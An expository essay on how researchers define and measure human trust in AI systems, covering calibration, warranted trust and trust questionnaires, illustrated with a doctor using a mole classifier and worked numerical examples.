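# Measuring human trust in AI systems, and whether explanations calibrate it

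## What it means to trust a machine

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something by relying on it. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study trust because people both accept output from systems that fail and ignore systems that would have helped. Much of the research asks how to measure trust, and whether explaining a system's output brings people's trust closer to the level the system warrants. To make sense of either question, we first need to distinguish a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech and in a good deal of published research.

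Suppose a family doctor photographs a mole on a patient's back and runs the picture through a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. It labels the mole "benign", though she had half suspected melanoma. She can send the patient home or refer him to a dermatologist, and she may not learn for months whether the label was right. Her trust is an attitude, meaning how far she expects the classifier to help her get this diagnosis right. Her reliance is her behaviour, meaning whether she acts on the label and sends him home. Trustworthiness is a property of the classifier, meaning how well it sorts moles like this one, photographed with a camera like hers on skin like this patient's. An engineer could estimate its trustworthiness by running it on a few thousand moles with known biopsy results, but that would not measure the doctor's trust.

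Each of the three can occur without the others. The doctor may trust the classifier and still refer the patient, because a missed melanoma is so much worse than a wasted appointment. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give an everyday example: a driver says that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but stays on her usual road. People can also rely on something without trusting it. The clinic's rules may oblige the doctor to follow the label, or she may have forty people in the waiting room and no time to question it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because he knows that a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. There is some evidence that this happens with AI too. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026),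 in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much on advice from either.

People can trust or rely on a machine more or less than its trustworthiness warrants, and such mismatches have led to the loss of ships and aircraft. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 engineering review, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. The crew's failure to intervene is reliance, which an investigator can observe, but their trust in the system is an inference from that behavior, though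 a natural one.

### From colleagues to machines

Most definitions of trust in machines come from research on trust between people. Mayer and colleagues, who studied organisations, criticised researchers for confusing trust with its causes and results. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Only acting on this willingness carries risk, and on their account a person acts when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive.

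This willingness depends partly on beliefs about the other party, and Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of candidates to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. In their example, a junior colleague might hesitate to confess a mistake to a would-be mentor known for great ability and honesty, having seen no sign that the mentor would protect him. Predictability is not enough either, since a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable but gives them no reason to bring it.

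This is hard to apply to a classifier because Mayer and colleagues meant it for parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk, they say, but he does not trust the weather. Some philosophers hold that a classifier is much closer to the weather than to a colleague: real trust needs a party capable of good will or of answering to norms, so people can only rely on machines. Everett and colleagues reply that, even if this is correct, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This reply does not refute the philosophers, since it concerns what people feel and believe rather than what trust really is, but those feelings and beliefs are what a measurement of trust has to be about.

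Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation. Their account borrows a sequence from the psychology of attitudes, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. They treat trust as an attitude rather than a behaviour because many other things affect whether an operator switches the automation on, including workload, confidence in one's own skill, and the effort of engaging it. A researcher who defines trust as switching the automation on will count all of these as trust.

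They also translated the three beliefs about colleagues into three kinds of information about a machine. Performance is what the automation does and has done, that is, how reliable, predictable and capable it is. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. In the doctor's case, performance is the classifier's record on moles, process is whether it responds to the mole or to the ruler next to it, and purpose is whether its makers designed it for family doctors. Ability corresponds closely to performance, but integrity corresponds less closely to process because an algorithm has no principles to keep. Lee and See link integrity to process through consistency of action.

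Explanations affect trust mostly through process, meaning how the system works. Lee and See expected operators to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and it seems capable of reaching their goals in the situation at hand. Understanding an algorithm does not necessarily make it seem capable. For example, a doctor who learns that the classifier responds to rulers ought to trust it less. Lee and See also thought that people infer one kind of information from another, such as a sound method from a good record, and that trust is sturdier when it has several bases rather than one.

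The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because trust has no role without them. If the doctor already had the biopsy result, she could check the label against it and would not need to trust anything. If the photograph came from a training exercise, with nobody's health at stake, she could accept the label without risk, and an observer would learn little about her attitude from seeing her accept it. The same concern applies to any experiment whose participants lose nothing by following bad advice.

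One tradition treats trust as an intention and the other treats it as an attitude. Wisniewski and colleagues, who describe the two papers as the most cited sources for definitions of trust in AI, argue that the papers agree on more than the word. In their account, a person first has an attitude toward the machine, then weighs it against perceived risk, meaning everything they stand to gain or lose apart from the machine, and so forms an intention to rely on it or not. The driver who stays on her usual road may think well of the navigation system but even better of the road. Wisniewski and colleagues use "trust" for the intention and "perceived trustworthiness" for the attitude, which is reasonable, but Lee and See use "trust" for the attitude. Readers of this literature have to check which one an author means, and often the author has not decided. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in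 *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI with multi-item questionnaires. Thirteen started from the definition by Mayer and colleagues, and thirteen gave no clear definition.

### Beliefs and feelings

Trust as an attitude can be further divided into cognitive trust, which rests on beliefs about competence, reliability and way of working, and affective trust, which rests on feelings such as comfort or attachment. This distinction also began in research on trust between colleagues. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, surveyed 194 managers and professionals about a particular person they worked with in another department. Respondents rated eleven statements from 1 to 7. Six concerned beliefs, such as that the colleague's track record gave no reason to doubt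 their competence. The other five concerned feelings, such as that both would feel a loss if one of them moved away.

The two sets of answers correlated at 0.63, high enough to question whether they measure different things. McAllister tested this by treating them as a single factor, which made the statistical model fit the data significantly worse. The two kinds of trust also had different correlates. Feelings-based trust was higher where the two people met often and where the colleague went out of their way to help, while belief-based trust was related to neither once the model accounted for the other variables.

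Whether trust seems to track trustworthiness can depend heavily on how researchers measure trustworthiness. McAllister expected managers to have stronger belief-based trust in colleagues who did their jobs reliably. He found no relation when the colleagues rated their own reliability, but they rated themselves 6.2 out of 7 on average, with little spread, so there was little variation to relate to trust. Performance ratings from a third person, usually a superior, did correlate with belief-based trust, at 0.40. Trustworthiness is at least easier to measure in a classifier, because one can count its errors.

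Madsen and Gregor made the same division for computers in 2000. They described trust in a computer system as confidence in it and a willingness to act, much as McAllister had described trust in a colleague, and built a questionnaire with cognitive and affective parts. According to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to that questionnaire, the affective parts were the stronger indicators of trust. Glikson and Woolley used the same two terms for trust in AI in their 2020 review of the empirical research.

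Researchers mostly agree on which attributes belong to cognitive trust. Aquilino and colleagues class attributes such as competence and functionality as cognitive, and benevolence and care as affective. Integrity is harder to place, because a person can judge coolly whether someone keeps their word and can also warm to them for it. They allow both readings. By their count, 43 of the 45 studies measured at least one cognitive attribute, and 24 measured an affective one. They hypothesize that cognitive trust matters more where the stakes are high, as in medicine, and affective trust matters more where a system seems human and people use it constantly.

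Cognitive trust can be mistaken. The doctor's belief that the classifier rarely misses a melanoma is cognitive trust whether she got it from a validation study or from a confident salesman. Whether the belief is well founded is a separate question, about warrant, and whether its strength matches the system's reliability is a question about calibration.

### Trust which AI, to do what?

In the most recent broad review of the psychology, Everett and colleagues (2026) mainly argue that "trust in AI" is not one thing. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot make people trust it, because people infer whether to trust it from whatever cues they have. People can therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves.

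Trust also has more than one dimension. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which is close to cognitive trust, from moral trust, which concerns whether the system seems ethical and sincere. Sincerity was rarely a concern with older algorithms, but it is with chatbots that have a reputation for lying. In a preprint covering 20 AI systems, perceived performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some systems, such as Google Maps, and perceived morality was stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

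Trust varies with context. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for human resources. In one review, average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 was about 47 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues warn that some of a gap like this may come from who took part, or from how people in different countries use rating scales. Trust also depends on whose interests a system serves. People trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians, though this difference has little to do with how well either car drives.

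Mayer and colleagues insisted in 1995 that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the addition "to do what?". Everett and colleagues depart from this older scheme because they doubt that one can fully separate a person's assessment of a system's abilities from trust in the system, and they think it may not even be desirable to try. They concede that the two do not correlate perfectly, since trust also depends on a person's general readiness to trust. A doctor's belief about a system's error rate may well make up most of her trust in it. It is still worth asking about both, because an explanation could change one without changing the other.

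### Explanations and confidence scores

In this research, an explanation is information that comes with an output and is meant to show why the system produced it or why a person should believe it. A feature attribution gives each input, such as a patient's age or the width of a mole, a number for how strongly it pushed the output one way or the other. A saliency map does this for images by colouring the regions that most affected the output. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases with their known diagnoses. A written rationale gives reasons for the answer in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates before its answer, which users see in full or as a summary.

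A confidence score such as "benign, 92%" gives the doctor a probability that the label is right but no reason for it. In Lee and See's terms, it describes expected performance on this one mole, whereas most explanations describe process. The classifier could return the same 92% for a mole with a smooth border and for a mole with a ruler beside it. A saliency map might show her the difference, if it accurately represents what the program computed.

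## When trust is warranted and when it is only high

A doctor who trusts her mole classifier more than its accuracy justifies may miss a melanoma. Her answers to a questionnaire cannot show whether her trust is warranted, because that also depends on how good the classifier is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study in explainable AI (XAI), describes calibration as a relation between trust and capability, and notes that much empirical work still measures trust with one overall self-report.

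### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See used three properties to describe the fit between trust and capability. One of them, calibration, is how closely a person's level of trust matches what the machine can do. People tend to misuse a machine when their trust exceeds its capability, and tend to leave a useful machine unused when their trust falls short. Lee and See call trust that falls short "distrust", but a doctor can trust a classifier too little without expecting it to fail. "Under-trust", which later authors use, is clearer because it allows "distrust" to mean an active expectation of failure or harm.

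The designers of *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that tracks trust while people work with an AI system, turned calibration into a subtraction. At each moment t, the software takes an estimate of the person's trust, H, and subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, M:

Δₜ = Hₜ − Mₜ

A person counts as well calibrated if the gap lies between −τ and τ, where τ is a threshold the designers choose. A gap above τ is over-trust, and a gap below −τ is under-trust. Riskier uses call for a smaller τ. The subtraction only makes sense if both estimates are on the same scale, which is hard to arrange because a 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire does not correspond to any particular error rate.

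Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the doctor tries three classifiers that classify 60%, 80% and 95% of moles correctly, and she expects them to classify 78%, 80% and 82% correctly. Her trust in the middle one is perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is poor, because her trust varies by only 4 points while their capability varies by 35. People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's trust hardly changed.

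Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, though they present this only as a possibility worth investigating. They describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency to trust automation with a "complacency" scale. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on the scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared to 18.7% for the others.

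Trust is specific when people trust the right parts of a system at the right times. A doctor whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the classifier on flat moles, where it does well, but not on raised ones, where it does badly. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it drops when the camera lens is dirty. How much specificity people need depends on the task. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts decision support, where the user has to judge case by case whether to use the system, with delegated tasks such as autonomous driving, where the user has to trust or reject the system as a whole. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, define calibrated trust separately for each user and scenario. They call trust in a system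 calibrated overall only if it is calibrated for all users in all scenarios, a standard that probably no widely used system meets.

### Trust with the right cause

A person can place the right amount of trust in a machine for bad reasons. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) defined trust in a way that takes the reasons into account. They start from the idea that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. Mayer and colleagues had insisted on the same point about trust in people. The contract might be that the classifier labels moles correctly, that it does not discriminate by race, or that it keeps the photographs private. Developers can state the contract, or users can assume it. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if they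 believe that it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does.

A contract specifies what a person trusts a system to do. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, a researcher on trust between people and machines, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. We can't say well how much he trusted the word processor overall, but we can ask whether he was right about each kind of document.

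Even when the contract is only that the model will be correct, Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting it means having access to the patterns that separate its right outputs from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than a coin toss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model predicts whether people will repay loans, and is right about 90% of applicants under forty and 10% of applicants over forty, with equally many of each. A loan officer who does not know this can do nothing useful with the model. If an explanation reveals the pattern, she can follow the model for younger applicants, take the opposite answer for older ones, and be right 90% of the time, though the model's accuracy is still 50%.

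By their definition, trust in a contract is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example of unwarranted trust, a user judges a model by its polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so this user will often trust good models. But if the developers made the model's predictions worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much.

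Trust that is at the correct level only by luck fails in the same way. Suppose a salesman tells the doctor that the classifier is right about 80% of moles. He made the figure up, but it happens to be true. Her trust is now calibrated, and as long as nothing changes, the classifier will do as well as she expects. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system can receive unwarranted trust in this way, and that the user may never feel betrayed. But if an update lowers the classifier's accuracy to 65%, the doctor's trust won't fall with it, because it was never based on the classifier's performance.

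Trust can also be warranted but at the wrong level. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who has low trust in a nearly perfect system and slightly higher trust in a perfect one. This person's trust rises with the system's quality but is much too low in both cases. Warranted trust is therefore not always calibrated, and the salesman's lucky figure shows that the reverse is also true. Many authors, including Jacovi and colleagues, nevertheless use the two words as near synonyms.

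Nobody perceives trustworthiness directly, so it can only cause trust through evidence. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when that evidence is the system's reasoning. The user must understand how the system actually reaches its output and find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning on the task. Patients do something similar when they trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests, is easy to follow, but laypeople cannot gain intrinsic trust from it if they have no idea how an expert would do the task. An explanation that misrepresents what the system computed cannot produce intrinsic trust either, however sensible it sounds. If it makes users more trusting, that added trust is not based on the system's actual reasoning, just as trust gained from a polished interface is not.

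Trust is extrinsic if it is based on the system's behaviour, such as its record in use, its score on a test set, or the verdict of an expert who has examined it. Similarly, people may trust a doctor because of her history of correct diagnoses or her degree from a demanding school. An evaluation supports extrinsic trust only if the test cases resemble the cases people will use the system for, the world has not changed much since the test, and the score measures how well the system fulfils the contract in question. For example, a classifier's high score on hospital photographs is poor evidence of how it will perform on pictures that patients take with their phones.

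Philosophers disagree about whether extrinsic evidence alone can warrant trust. According to *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust a system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, whereas Fan holds that opacity disqualifies such systems. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, a doctor's trust in the classifier could be warranted without any explanation, given good enough evidence of its past accuracy.

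To find out whether trust is warranted, it is not enough to ask users how much they trust the system. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping the model or by replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

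Changing a system's reliability and checking whether trust changes too is a sensible test of whether trust is warranted, but it is fair only if participants' evidence changes along with the system. A doctor who trusts a classifier because of a careful validation study will not notice if someone secretly degrades it overnight. Her trust was still warranted, because the study would have shown it if the classifier had been worse to begin with. The result may also depend on whether the experimenter makes the system better or worse. Liebherr and colleagues report that in some studies trust fell more when reliability dropped than it rose when reliability improved by a comparable amount, so making a model worse might make trust look more warranted than improving it would.

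Researchers sometimes ask instead whether users can predict a system's output, which they call simulatability. Jacovi and colleagues consider this measure useful but dangerous to rely on alone, because users may base their predictions on a cue that accompanies good performance only in the experiment.

### When distrust is the right response

People should expect a system to fail if it cannot keep a contract. Jacovi and colleagues call distrust warranted if the system's lack of capability causes it. They distinguish distrust from the mere absence of trust, since a doctor who has never heard of the classifier has no belief about it. Suppose she learns that it fails on moles under fingernails. Her distrust lets her avoid using it there and still use it for the rest of the body. If she could only trust or reject the classifier as a whole, she would have to either risk errors under fingernails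 or give up its help everywhere else.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations should increase trust in systems that can keep the contract and distrust in systems that cannot, rather than simply increase trust, as researchers commonly say. By this standard, an explanation that leads people to distrust a bad classifier has succeeded. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) say they think the field has neglected distrust, and cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured it. They also argue that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, which is partly a question about questionnaire data.

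### One hundred cases

How often people accept a system's output doesn't show whether their trust is warranted. If a tool is right 80% of the time and a person accepts 80% of its answers, they may still be accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. If their choices are unrelated to whether the answers are correct, they will accept about 80% of the wrong answers and reject about 20% of the right ones.

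Suppose the tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. For each question, a person either accepts the tool's answer or rejects it by giving the other one, so rejecting always turns a wrong answer into a right one and a right answer into a wrong one.

| What the person accepts | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Total accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
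| Everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| 80 outputs at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| 90% of right outputs, 30% of wrong ones | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |

If a tool is right on 80 of 100 outputs, a person who accepts them all gets 80 right answers. A person who accepts 80 at random has an acceptance rate that matches the tool's accuracy, but averages only 68 right answers: 64 from accepting right outputs and 4 from rejecting wrong ones.

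Another person can usually tell when the tool is wrong. They accept 72 of the 80 right outputs and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting the other 14 wrong outputs gives them 14 more right answers, for a total of 86. They accept 78 outputs, almost as many as the person who chose at random, but get 18 more answers right.

In fact, a person who accepts exactly 80 outputs can finish with anything from 60 to 100 right answers. If x of the accepted outputs are right, then 80 − x of them are wrong, and the person has rejected the remaining 20 − (80 − x) wrong ones. The total is

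x + 20 − (80 − x) = 2x − 60.

In the worst case, the person accepts all 20 wrong outputs, so x and the total are both 60. In the best case, the person accepts all 80 right outputs and gets everything right. A matching average is therefore not evidence of good judgement. The two cases differ in discrimination, which is how well the person's acceptances separate right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers have several formulas for measuring it.

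The rates can also differ when trust is calibrated. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone who correctly believes that the tool is 80% reliable, but has no idea which outputs are wrong, should accept all of them, since each is four times as likely to be right as wrong. Their acceptance rate is then 100%, although their trust is calibrated at 80%. For the doctor, the mistakes are not equally bad, so she may sensibly refer many patients whose moles are probably benign.

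### Is calibrated trust the right target?

Researchers do not agree on what appropriate trust is. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 articles, selected from 1,697 published between 2012 and June 2022. Some define appropriate trust as a match between trust and the system's reliability, others as a justified belief about the system's dispositions, and others by a calculation. One calculates it as the fraction of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right or rejected it when it was wrong, which is effectively the accuracy of their final decisions. By this definition, the person who accepts everything in the 100-case example shows 80% appropriate trust without exercising any judgement.

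Newer work has not settled the matter. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) defines calibrated trust as alignment between the user's reliance and the system's performance. If "reliance" means the acceptance rate, the person who accepts 80 outputs at random is perfectly calibrated.

Mehrotra and colleagues sort the definitions into beliefs, intentions and actions. They reserve "appropriate trust" for a person's belief that a system is as trustworthy as it really is. In their example, Mary doubts the accuracy of her new GPS but plans to use it on an unfamiliar route because some guidance is better than none. If the GPS is accurate, her plan to use it fits its actual trustworthiness, but her doubt doesn't. They also hold that appropriate trust need not be warranted, so they would count the doctor's lucky 80% as appropriate.

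Because of these disagreements, two studies that both report "appropriate trust" may not be comparable. I do not think the subject is hopeless, though, because most of the definitions describe something real.

If a study reports what people believed about a system, why they believed it and what they did, readers can compare the same measures across studies, even when the terms differ.

Philosophers who hold that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, would reject this vocabulary. *Caveat usor* (2023) calls them "trust sceptics", and contrasts them with "trust enthusiasts", who hold that once developers have built trustworthy AI, people can and should trust it. One of the sceptics' arguments is that if a stool collapses under someone, they may be hurt and annoyed, but the stool has not betrayed them, because it never had any intentions towards them.

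Jacovi and colleagues answer that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, so "reliance" is the wrong word for people's attitude. Like Everett and colleagues' reply, this concerns only what people believe about machines, and Jacovi and colleagues themselves say that AI has no real intent. It seems better to reply that trust does not always require goodwill. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* gives the example of an alarm clock that fails to go off before a flight. Its owner may feel betrayed without believing that the clock wished them well, because they had taken what the philosopher Thi Nguyen calls an "unquestioning attitude" towards it. Loi and a co-author, in a 2022 paper on medical AI, similarly draw on an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", which ties trust to whether a person needs to monitor the system during use. A doctor can certainly stop monitoring a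 classifier, and we can ask whether she should.

If the sceptics are right, researchers could replace "trust" with "confidence that the system will keep the contract", but it would still matter whether this confidence was too high and what caused it. The sceptics' view does matter for assigning responsibility, since it makes no sense to blame a classifier for a missed melanoma. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which people still play a fundamental role, and not to the artefact alone. Jacovi and colleagues exclude trust in developers from their definition because they regard it as trust between people, for which their notion of warrant is not well defined.

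Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept that calibrating trust is useful for some decisions, but think that researchers apply it far too widely. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance and the hiker was right to believe it, but this barely helps us judge whether the decision was good. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or called someone with more experience.

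Benk and Sokol explain this with a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, but not which outcome will occur. In a large-world problem, they may not know all the options or even what they want. Calibration needs a fixed standard of correctness, and large-world problems often lack one. The AI's advice may even change the person's goals, and with them the standard for judging the advice. Benk and Sokol therefore want people and AI tools to work out the goals and options together, and to "uncover, contest and negotiate" the uncertainties in the decision. This is hard to do when a tool offers one answer for the user to accept or reject.

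Part of the hiker's trouble is that the hiker never stated the contract. The tool could find the shorter path, but the hiker wanted to get home unhurt, and stating the contract would have exposed the difference. This does not fully answer the objection, because people who have not yet worked out what they want cannot state a contract. But Benk and Sokol offer an argument, not an experiment, so they have not shown that aiming for calibrated trust makes anyone's decisions worse. They also concede that it is hard to judge decisions by their process, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

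Large-world decisions usually contain small-world questions. Whatever the hiker wants, it helps to know whether the tool measures distances correctly. A doctor who is unsure how to weigh a patient's fear of surgery still needs to know how often a "benign" result is wrong. Calibrated trust is a reasonable target for these questions. An experiment that scores people against known answers can show whether their trust is calibrated, but not whether they asked the right question.

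## Questionnaires and how well they measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. A questionnaire, which psychologists also call a scale, is a set of statements or questions called items. Respondents rate each item, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of one badly worded item, but it doesn't help if most items are about something other than trust.

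### Twelve statements, scored two ways

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale in 2000. Scharowski and colleagues call it the Trust between People and Automation scale. Jian and colleagues collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, asked participants to rate them, and grouped similar ones. They used the groups to write twelve statements about a machine, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

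Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales (2025) call this procedure non-standard. Participants rated words, but the finished scale consists of sentences. Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into sentences, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the sentences. They also found no test of the scale's validity, that is, whether it measures trust rather than something else.

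Suppose two doctors at the same clinic rate the mole classifier. One has used it for a year and finds it dependable, but has been wary of it since it once missed a melanoma. The other started work yesterday and has never used it. The table gives shortened versions of the statements.

| Statement about the classifier | Experienced doctor | New doctor |
|---|---|---|
| It is deceptive | 1 | 1 |
| It is underhanded | 1 | 1 |
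| I am suspicious of it | 5 | 1 |
| I am wary of it | 6 | 1 |
| It will do harm | 4 | 1 |
| I am confident in it | 5 | 4 |
| It provides security | 4 | 4 |
| It has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| It is dependable | 6 | 4 |
| It is reliable | 6 | 4 |
| I can trust it | 5 | 3 |
| I am familiar with it | 6 | 1 |
| Distrust score (average of the first five) | 3.40 | 1.00 |
| Trust score (average of the last seven) | 5.14 | 3.43 |
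| Single score | 4.92 | 4.92 |

Jian and colleagues thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, which implies a single score. To calculate it, a researcher reverses the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, so that a 6 for wariness becomes a 2. The experienced doctor's five distrust ratings become 7, 7, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 23. Her seven trust ratings add up to 36, so the total is 59 and the average of all twelve ratings is 4.92. Other researchers leave the distrust ratings as they are and report separate averages for trust and distrust.

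The two doctors have the same single score but very different attitudes. The experienced doctor has reasons for confidence and reasons for caution, while the new doctor has hardly any of either. If T is the trust score and D the distrust score, the single score is

(7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12

so anyone who has both scores can calculate the single one, but nobody can recover the two scores from it. The statement about familiarity distorts the result further. The new doctor's 1 only records that she has never used the classifier, but without it her trust score would be 3.83 instead of 3.43.

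Only some of the twelve statements measure cognitive trust. Those using "dependable" and "reliable" clearly do, because they describe how well the machine works. The statement about confidence is ambiguous, since confidence in a machine may come from beliefs, feelings or both. Wariness is closer to a feeling, and "deceptive" and "underhanded" concern intentions, which a mole classifier does not have. Researchers therefore can't measure cognitive trust by averaging all twelve ratings.

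### Scales that separate beliefs from feelings

Madsen and Gregor's scale has 25 items in five groups of five. Three groups cover cognitive trust: reliability (for example, whether the system analyses problems consistently), technical competence (whether its advice is as good as a highly competent person's) and understandability (whether the user knows how it will behave next time). The other two, personal attachment and faith, cover affective trust. One attachment item is about whether the user would feel a sense of loss if the system became unavailable, much like McAllister's item about losing a colleague.

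The faith items measure belief in the system without evidence. Someone who agrees with one of them feels certain that the system will solve a difficult problem, even with no reason to expect it. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, this is unwarranted trust. Averaging all 25 items would just give that person a higher score, so it is better to report the groups of items separately.

Robert Hoffman and colleagues built a trust scale for explainable AI. They borrowed most of its eight items from older scales and inferred from this overlap that their scale was reliable. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. Six items are mainly cognitive: whether the tool works well, is predictable, is reliable, gives right answers, works quickly and does better than a human novice. The other two are about being wary of the tool and liking to use it. Hoffman and colleagues recommended repeating the measurement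 during an experiment, because trust changes with experience.

One of the items creates a problem for research on calibration. To agree that the tool is reliable, respondents must also agree that they can count on it to be correct all the time. A doctor who correctly believes that the classifier is right about 80% of moles should therefore disagree, and would get a lower trust score than a doctor who wrongly thinks it never fails. This is fine if the score is only meant to measure how much people trust the tool, but it means that a rise in the score is not necessarily an improvement in calibration.

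A newer scale, from *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024), uses pairs of opposite adjectives instead of statements. People place an assistant somewhere between, for example, "incompetent" and "competent". The researchers started with 33 pairs drawn from older scales of trust in people and computers. In their first survey, 151 participants each read two short scenarios about a human or AI assistant, in settings such as medical diagnosis and self-driving taxis, and rated the assistant on every pair. The researchers then dropped six pairs that did not clearly belong to one kind of trust, leaving 18 cognitive pairs, on reliability, competence, understandability and integrity, and nine affective pairs, on qualities such as empathy, care and patience.

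Across the original 33 pairs, the cognitive and affective parts correlated at 0.78. In a follow-up experiment, 44 participants read replies to a lonely user from two chatbots, only one of which was written to seem caring. Participants rated the caring chatbot 0.95 points higher on the affective part, which has a seven-point range, but also 0.80 points higher on the cognitive part. The higher cognitive rating may be reasonable, since warmth is arguably part of being competent at emotional support. But a higher cognitive score does not always mean that people think a system is more accurate.

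Shang and colleagues then varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, in conversations about a Wi-Fi problem and a conflict between people. Among the 168 participants, warmth made little difference to overall trust if the chatbot seemed competent, but a substantial difference if it did not. This is some evidence for measuring the two kinds of trust separately, even though they are usually correlated.

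A score's name doesn't always show what the score measures. In *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition*, the "cognitive trust" items are about whether respondents understand the AI, while items about competence belong to "functionality trust". Both sets of items are about beliefs, so both measure cognitive trust. Readers need to see the items to compare two studies.

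### Reliability, factors and validity

A reliable scale gives consistent results. One way to check this is to give people the same questionnaire twice, but trust should change as people use a system, so a changed answer need not be an error. Most researchers instead report internal consistency, which is how strongly the answers to different items go together. They usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose correlations with one another average r, the standardised version is

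α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Values of Cronbach's alpha near 1 mean high consistency. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.92, while three such items have an alpha of 0.75. A long scale can therefore reach a high alpha even if its items are only moderately related.

A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure one thing. Suppose that, after reverse-scoring, the five distrust items correlate with one another at 0.7, as do the seven trust items, but distrust items correlate with trust items at only 0.4. The items clearly form two groups, but alpha for all twelve is still 0.93.

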